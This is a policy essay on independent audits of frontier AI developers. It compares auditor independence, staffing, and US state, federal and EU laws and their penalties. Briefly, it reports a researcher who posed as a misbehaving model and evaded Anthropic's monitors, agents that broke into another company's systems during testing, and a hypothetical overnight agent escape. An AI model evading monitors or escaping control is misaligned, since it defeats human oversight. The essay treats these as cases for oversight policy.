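Anthropic's system of three access levels could add to this pressure. SecureBio is at the lowest level, where it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. CNA reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review. It is sensible to test a new partner before trusting it with secrets, but a company under review should not decide whether its reviewer moves up a level.

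*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades an auditor's independence by who controls it. A company that reviews itself gets the lowest grade, followed by a second team under the same managers and an outside organisation that the company pays. For the highest grade, someone other than the company must appoint and pay the auditor, and the auditor must have enforceable rights of access. METR's refusal of payment is not enough to earn that grade. Only a law, or a contract that the developer cannot easily end, could give METR secure access.

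Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum. If auditors had a legal right of access, they might get all the documents they asked for but less help understanding them.

### Auditors that share the developer's model

Auditors increasingly use AI to read logs and reports, and these tools may have the same blind spots as the systems they check. *Who Audits Whom* considers a fault that the audited system misses with probability p<sub>A</sub> and an AI auditor misses with probability p<sub>B</sub>. If ρ is the correlation between the two misses, standard probability theory gives the chance that both miss it:

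P(both miss) = p<sub>A</sub>p<sub>B</sub> + ρ√[p<sub>A</sub>(1 − p<sub>A</sub>)p<sub>B</sub>(1 − p<sub>B</sub>)]

If two auditors each miss 10 per cent of faults and their mistakes are unrelated (ρ = 0), 1 per cent of faults will get past both. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, 5.5 per cent will get past both.

This is a practical problem because METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack in which the same model had taken part. A different model might make different mistakes, though even models from rival companies can share some weaknesses. People should still read a random sample of the original records.

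### Examiners' pay and expertise

A government examiner does not depend on fees from the developer, but she may want to work there for the salary. OpenAI advertised a safety research job at $295,000 to $445,000 a year, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. METR has offered up to $503,000. A government agency would struggle to match either, even if it had the same freedom to set pay as bank regulators.

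Low pay can also lead to a subtler form of capture. If an examiner does not understand how a developer monitors its agents, she has to ask its engineers, and she may gradually adopt their view of which risks matter, even if she never wants a job there. Hughes warns that pressure from supervised companies can distort examiners' assessments, and wants staff who fully understand the technology.

The agency could hire a few highly paid specialists to work at every developer and use ordinary examiners for interviews, records and follow-up. It could also borrow engineers from universities for a year or two. It would still need enough permanent experts to notice when a specialist was wrong.

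### The size of the evaluator sector

Until recently, evaluators were short of money. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR appealed for funds for its three main lines of work. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC. Vals AI, which tests how well models do industry tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million.

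Foundations and wealthy individuals provide most of METR's funding. Some donors probably support it because they worry about AI, which could make reassuring findings less welcome. However, donors do not control METR's access to developers.

Staff are now harder to find than funding. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it cannot hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR had about 35 employees at the time and still had fewer than 50 in October.

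It has done a lot with them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers March to June, when it published a study of risks at four developers, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and reviewed part of Anthropic's risk assessment. One researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. (The monitors would have caught him or her almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.)

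But METR cannot cover everything. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine reports on particular models from 2025 and two from 2026, the later one from September. The drop is partly deliberate, because METR now thinks it more useful to assess whole companies periodically. None of the listed reports, which go back to 2023, is about a Google model, though METR's study of four developers did include Google.

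Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that METR's six people at Anthropic can keep up with all the documents that employee-level access gives them. In comments published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that they will find real problems where they have time to look and leave the rest unexamined.

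A rough calculation supports him. Apollo's six people will spend four months at OpenAI on one subject, which is 24 person-months of work. If each of the rating's five components took that much work every year, one developer would need ten full-time auditors and five developers would need 50. Re-checking a fifth of the work would take another ten. The total of 60 is more than METR's entire staff, and it leaves out continuous monitoring.

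Sixty auditors on METR's top advertised salary would cost about $30 million a year, less than the $50 million to $250 million that Koivula and Tlaie's levy might raise from five companies. Finding them would be harder, because experienced evaluators already have work, and someone who is good at testing models may know little about protecting a data centre.

Small evaluators must also protect themselves from attackers. METR (2026) disclosed two notable security incidents that year, including the theft in March of a key that gave access to public models. It believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. An evaluator with access to several developers' secrets would be a much more valuable target, so a supervisor should check an evaluator's security before giving it any secrets.

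### Signs that outsiders can see

Customers, journalists and legislators cannot repeat an audit, but they can look for signs that an auditor is too friendly with the developer or too busy. Any of these signs may have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Results cluster just inside the limit | The auditor is adjusting them, as in Gujarat | The developer aims for the limit |
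| The audit costs less than the work should | The auditor is skipping tests | Better software has made the tests cheaper |
| A developer changes auditors and its results improve at once | It found a more lenient one | It fixed its faults first |
| One developer provides much of the auditor's income | The auditor cannot afford to lose it | The auditor is new and has few clients |
| Lead auditors often go to work for the developer | They were hoping for jobs | Few other employers need their skills |
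| The auditor never objects to a redaction | It is afraid of losing access | The redactions were reasonable |
| Reports rely on samples and written answers from the developer | The auditor has too few people to check | The question was narrow |
| Outsiders keep finding incidents that the auditor missed | It lacks time, skill or access | The incidents were outside its remit |

METR's recent study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic shows why these signs need careful reading. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, but Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR disclosed that some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions were missing. This disclosure suggests independence, but readers still cannot check an important part of the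 argument.

The law could make the other signs easier to see by requiring every auditor to publish its fees, the hours it worked, its other business with the developer and the results of any re-checks. AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluators, already calls for disclosure of financial dependence. A developer that dismissed its auditor should also have to publish the reason, together with the auditor's reply.

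## Testing current laws and agreements against the design

As of December 2026, a frontier developer can refuse all outside auditors without breaking any American law. Illinois will require the larger developers to admit an outside auditor starting in 2028. California is setting up a voluntary system of verifiers, and a more ambitious bill is in committee in Congress. European officials can already inspect a model, but the law sets no regular schedule for inspections.

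How closely each law or agreement matches the design depends on who audits the developer, what baseline they audit against, what access they have, what the public can read, whether anyone rates the developer, and what penalties follow.

### What each arrangement requires

The Illinois law is SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and that developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the audit duty covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law takes effect in January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duties to have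 a safety framework and to have it audited begin a year later.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, make large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Neither requires an annual outside audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York has put its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks.

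California added two laws on auditors in September. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how private firms can qualify as independent verification organizations. AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and forbids anyone who is not on it to sell certain audits after that. SB 813 also creates working groups to advise on standards. (An expert group was due to report to the state in November 2026, but it is unclear whether it has done so.)

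The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The EU appointed 60 independent experts in June, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

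A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply with the act. Under its safety chapter, developers should generally use outside evaluators, but they are exempt in some cases, such as when they cannot find qualified ones. Meta refused to sign the code.

The federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it was referred to two committees the same day. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer would hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own framework. A very large one would also hire a licensed verifier, who would judge at least every six months whether the framework and the company's conduct were good enough. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors would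 have to reintroduce it.

The White House accord of 29 September and the two companies' contracts with evaluators are voluntary. The table compares all of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who audits | Baseline | Access | What the public sees | Rating | Penalties for developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | An independent third party the developer retains | The act, including the developer's own framework | A legal right, on terms set in the act | Audit results, on terms set in the act | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
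| California SB 53 | Nobody | The developer's own framework | No right for auditors | The framework and reports on new models | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | A verifier or registered auditor, if the developer wants one | State law and the verifier's methods | Whatever the developer agrees to | Details of the auditor, but not necessarily its findings | None | None |
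| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Nobody, though a state office oversees developers | The developer's own framework | No right for auditors | The framework and reports on new models | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code | The Commission or its experts; outside evaluators under the code | General duties, with detail in the code | Documents, the model and its source code on demand | Summaries, where the code calls for them | None | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |
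| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | A hired auditor, and a licensed verifier for the largest developers | The developer's framework, federal minimums and a test of benefit against risk | Necessary records, staff and systems | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | None | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | None that binds in law | No legal right | No legal duty | None | None |
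| Anthropic's contracts | METR, Accenture's Faculty and others | The company's own claims and risk assessments | Up to that of an employee, with exceptions | Evaluators' reports, though newer evaluators need approval | None | None beyond bad publicity |
| OpenAI's contracts | Apollo Research and three other groups | The claims each group agrees to examine | What each evaluation needs | Reports, after OpenAI redacts confidential material | None | None beyond bad publicity |

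### Who can avoid an audit

California has built most of an audit system. SB 53 requires developers to write and follow a safety framework, SB 813 will provide a way to identify people competent to check it, and AB 1405 will provide a way to discipline auditors who misbehave. But no law requires a developer to hire an auditor. The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) expressly leaves developers free to operate without an audit, and the Office of Sen. McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

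SB 813 lost most of the legal protection it first offered developers for volunteering. In an early version, a developer sued over an injury could defend itself by showing that a private body had certified its model. A later version only presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and let the victim prove otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

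This is better for victims, but a company that expects few lawsuits now has little reason to pay for an audit.

The Illinois law may supply the missing customers. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the laws of California, New York and Illinois amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere. SB 813 also requires California's agency to accept, where practicable, audits that a company has already commissioned to meet similar requirements, so one audit could serve both states. But California's criteria for verifiers are due on 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois duty begins, and its registry may not open for another year after that. The first Illinois auditors may have to start work before California has approved anyone.

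A well-funded developer with little revenue could escape the audits. Illinois's law covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act would require audits only of companies that had both spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years. A laboratory that raised $10 billion from investors, trained a frontier model and sold nothing would not have to admit an auditor under either law.

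The new under secretary of commerce who would run the federal scheme could not close this gap, because the bill lets her raise the thresholds but not lower them. The bill's sponsors could close it by dropping the revenue test for any company that spends enough. The EU act avoids the problem by basing its threshold on computing power, but it mainly covers models that a developer puts on the European market, so a company that did not release its best model might still escape the act.

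### Baselines that developers write themselves

The Illinois audit tests, in large part, whether a developer complies with its own framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) requires the framework to address subjects such as cybersecurity, governance and the risks of using models internally. As with any audit against a company's own policy, vague promises are the safest. Developer X would risk less by promising to "monitor agents appropriately" than by promising that staff will notice an escape within 15 minutes.

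The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by having the under secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. A developer that significantly changed its framework would have to publish its reasons within 30 days, but could still weaken the framework as long as it met the minimum requirements.

The bill's drafting needs some work. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says frameworks must conform to the minimum requirements, but the bill's list of what a framework must contain does not mention them. The fines apply to breaches of the section containing that list, and the minimums come from a different section, so a developer could argue that it cannot be fined for a framework that falls short of them.

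Verifiers would apply a second standard, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Congress would at least state how much risk the public should accept, which it never did for banks.

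But nobody could apply the standard precisely. Suppose a model's medical research is likely to save 1,000 lives, and there is a small chance that terrorists will use the model to kill 100,000 people. The model passes if that chance is 0.1 per cent, an expected loss of 100 lives, and fails if it is 2 per cent, an expected loss of 2,000. No current test can distinguish between those two probabilities. The standard also permits a larger risk of disaster as a model becomes more useful, which many people would reject if a legislator proposed it openly. The verifier could instead check a developer against a list of disasters to prevent and attackers to withstand.

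### Access and models kept inside the company

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to giving an auditor the access she needs. The verifier could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, as far as her work reasonably required. Any security restrictions would have to be "narrowly tailored", and she would have to describe in her report any that materially limited her. Her work would also have to cover models the developer used only internally.

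The yearly auditor would be in a weaker position. The developer could forbid her to take notes or copy anything, and the bill does not require those restrictions to be narrow. She could manage without notes when reading a few board papers, but not when analysing transcripts on the scale that METR faced at OpenAI. The bill's sponsors should give both kinds of auditor the verifier's terms and the use of secure machines.

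A competing bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, might not cover the incident that prompted it. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to shut a system down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers only systems offered to outsiders and only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI had not released the model, and the breach began in a test.

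The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours of any "loss of control" of a frontier model, whether or not the developer was testing the model. The bill does not define loss of control, but agents breaking into another company's computers would surely qualify.

Anthropic's contract already gives METR much the same access as the bill would. But if Anthropic withdrew that access, METR could probably do nothing except complain publicly.

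### Who controls the published version

Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, a verifier would send her full report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. This is one of the bill's best features, since the developer could not soften a finding before the government read it. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a redacted copy and a summary, and would have to describe and justify what it removed.

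The company, however, would write the summary and decide first what to redact. It could make redactions reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, security, public safety or its "risk-prevention mechanisms". That last category could cover most of what a verifier examines, including whether anyone watches the agents at night. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction, and the under secretary would have 30 days to rule. The bill gives the verifier no right to challenge redactions and does not specify what happens if the company loses. It should require the company to restore the passage within a few days and bar it from redacting the verifier's main conclusion.

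The rules for the yearly audit contradict each other. One clause gives the under secretary only the redacted report, while another requires the developer to send her an unredacted copy of anything it redacts. A court could probably reconcile the two clauses, but the sponsors could remove the conflict with a one-sentence amendment.

California's SB 813 requires less. A verifier will report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its funding, but it does not have to publish its findings about any developer. Customers therefore may not learn which companies failed its security tests.

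### Findings that nobody has to fix

Suppose Developer X is a very large developer and the FRONTIER Act is in force. The verifier's report arrives on day 0, describes the nine-hour escape and recommends that the company close the forgotten connection and monitor its agents around the clock. By day 14 Developer X must tell the verifier what it has done or plans to do. By day 21 the verifier must give her opinion on whether that is enough. By day 30 the company must send the under secretary a report that includes this opinion.

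Suppose Developer X closes the connection but decides that overnight monitoring is too expensive, and the verifier says the fix is inadequate. The bill does not clearly require the company to do anything more. It sets fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, missing a deadline or misleading the government, but not for leaving a fault in place. The under secretary could order another assessment, which would probably find the same fault. She might be able to use her power to make rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action", but that phrase appears among the rules for licensing verifiers, and a developer would argue that it applies only to verifiers.

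The next step after a written opinion is an emergency order, with which the secretary of commerce could suspend all or part of a model's development, release or internal use if it posed a present or impending catastrophic risk. Poor monitoring at night would seldom meet that test. The bill therefore has no sanction between an opinion and an emergency order, much as bank supervisors before 1966 had little between giving advice and closing the bank. A power to order a specific repair by a set date, with a daily fine for missing it, would fill most of the gap.

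The emergency order was drafted more carefully. The secretary could issue a provisional order at once if there was no time for a warning, but it would expire within 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on current facts. It would normally cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so Developer X could not avoid the order by renaming a project. Each order would have to state the conditions for ending it. Anyone who deliberately defied an order could face ten years in prison.

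This procedure would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. It would rule out improvised restrictions like June's export controls on Anthropic's models, at least where officials gave that reason. The drawback is that a cabinet member whom the president can dismiss would hold the whole power. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but could ignore her advice.

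The lack of a rating in any of these arrangements matters less than the lack of a repair order, because there are so few developers that a supervisor can read every report. Common grades would still help the supervisor see whether two verifiers were applying the same standard. The FRONTIER Act already lets the under secretary set minimum requirements for verifiers' assessments, and these could probably include component grades without new legislation.

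### A fixed fine against a share of revenue

Most of the American penalties are fixed amounts, while the European one grows with the company. The maximum EU fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is:

maximum fine = the larger of (0.03 × worldwide annual turnover) and €15 million

The percentage takes over once turnover passes €500 million (15 million ÷ 0.03). Every frontier developer with substantial sales is well above that.

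Suppose Developer X reports unaudited annual revenue of $20 billion. The table shows what it could owe. The two federal examples assume a 90-day breach and a 30-day refusal to obey an emergency order.

| Penalty | Maximum | Share of unaudited revenue | Time taken to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation in California, or a first one in Illinois or New York | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
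| A repeat violation in Illinois or New York | $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, 90-day breach | $90 million | 0.45% | 39 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, 30 days' defiance of an emergency order | $300 million | 1.5% | 5½ days |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |

The state would need to prove about 200 repeat violations to reach the European maximum. The EU fine also exceeds the $400 million needed to deter the early release in the example above, while the state fines are far below that amount. An audit might cost more than $1 million, so a company that cared only about money could refuse to commission one and pay the fine. In practice, bad publicity would probably deter it from refusing, especially if it sold to governments.

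The European figure may be too high, because the act uses turnover for the previous financial year, while AI companies often give an "annualised" revenue, which multiplies a recent month by twelve. If Developer X's $20 billion is an annualised figure and the company was growing quickly, its turnover last year might have been only $9 billion. The maximum fine would then be $270 million, too little to deter the early release. The Commission may also impose far less than the maximum, because it must keep fines proportionate. It has had the power to fine these developers only since August.

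Unlike a fine set as a percentage of revenue, a daily fine keeps growing until the company stops the violation, so it works well against a developer that refuses to let a verifier in. It is less suited to a decision that is over in a day, such as releasing a model without a promised test, unless a court treats every day the model stays on sale as a new violation. A law could charge the larger of a daily fine and a share of revenue.

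### Developers still choose their auditors

In Illinois, in California and under the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. SB 813 and the federal bill forbid payments that depend on the result, so a developer can't pay more for a favorable audit, but the auditor can still fear losing a client.

The FRONTIER Act does give verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer then failed to carry out. The rating agencies of 2008 had no comparable reason to report problems. A nervous verifier might list every conceivable fault, but excessive reporting would be easier to manage than silence. The rule still depends on someone discovering the inadequate safeguards, and the under secretary's power to order repeat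 assessments is probably the best way to find them before an accident.

The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe. To win, a victim would have to prove wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. This protection should persuade small firms to agree to verify dangerous systems, and victims could still sue the developer. But a verifier that was merely careless would risk only its licence.

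California weakened its limits on auditors joining the companies they audit before it passed the law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law forbids them to seek or accept such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. Auditors can therefore apply to a developer as soon as they finish auditing it, which leaves little protection against their favoring a company they hope to join.

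### Federal law and the states

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting about catastrophic risk. Trahan's July summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. If Congress passed that version in March 2027, Illinois could not enforce its audits in January 2028, and the federal audits might not begin until March 2028. The most demanding part of the scheme, which requires the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier, might not start until late 2028 or 2029. The licensing rules could take until September 2027, and those developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier.

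On 19 November Trahan released a new summary of a revised bill that would let stronger state laws survive. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the bill had not appeared. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes the argument at a conference on 1 December. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wanted one consistent standard and warned that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. Alan Butler, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wanted Congress to match the strongest protections states have adopted.

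Schruers's point about small businesses has little force here, because these audit laws cover only very large companies. Conflicting instructions could still waste the time of auditors, who are scarce. A federal minimum under which one audit counted in every state would avoid most of the duplication and let Illinois or New York ask for more.

The new Congress may be more receptive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democrats' majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate, but say it is still unclear what form their work on AI will take. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. The president could veto any of these bills. He has also ordered a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, so Illinois may have to defend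 its audits in court even if Congress does nothing.

### What an amendment could fix

California could make audits compulsory with one short amendment to SB 53 requiring every large developer to hire a verifier approved under SB 813. California should wait until it has approved several verifiers, or the first will have a monopoly. Illinois already requires audits and mainly needs firmer minimum standards and a larger fine. Capping the fine at 3 per cent of revenue instead of $3 million would raise Developer X's maximum to $600 million.

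New York has no auditors for AI developers, but it has an AI office inside an agency with experience examining financial firms. The legislature could give that office the power to enter a developer's offices, question its staff and order it to fix problems. The office would then be the closest thing in America to a bank supervisor for AI, although it would need to hire engineers to use those powers well.

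The EU needs new legislation less than the other jurisdictions do. The Commission can already evaluate models, demand source code and impose large fines. It could also examine one subject at every major developer each year. The EU would probably need to amend the AI Act to make developers commission a yearly audit of the whole company, because a requirement in the code of practice would not bind a developer that declined to sign it.

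The FRONTIER Act is the easiest to change because it is not yet law. Its sponsors should first add a repair order. An independent body to assign verifiers would be the next most useful addition, though the companies would resist it more than the repair order.

The White House accord would have no legal force even if it were better worded. The president can ask companies to accept an auditor, and the government can refuse to buy from those that don't, but only Congress can authorise a fine for refusing. Anthropic and OpenAI could use their contracts with METR and Apollo to promise two years of guaranteed access, freedom to publish, and compensation if either company ended the arrangement early. These promises would be useful, and the companies could sign them this month. But a contract cannot bind a rival that refuses to sign, and it cannot give METR the government's power to halt a training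 run.
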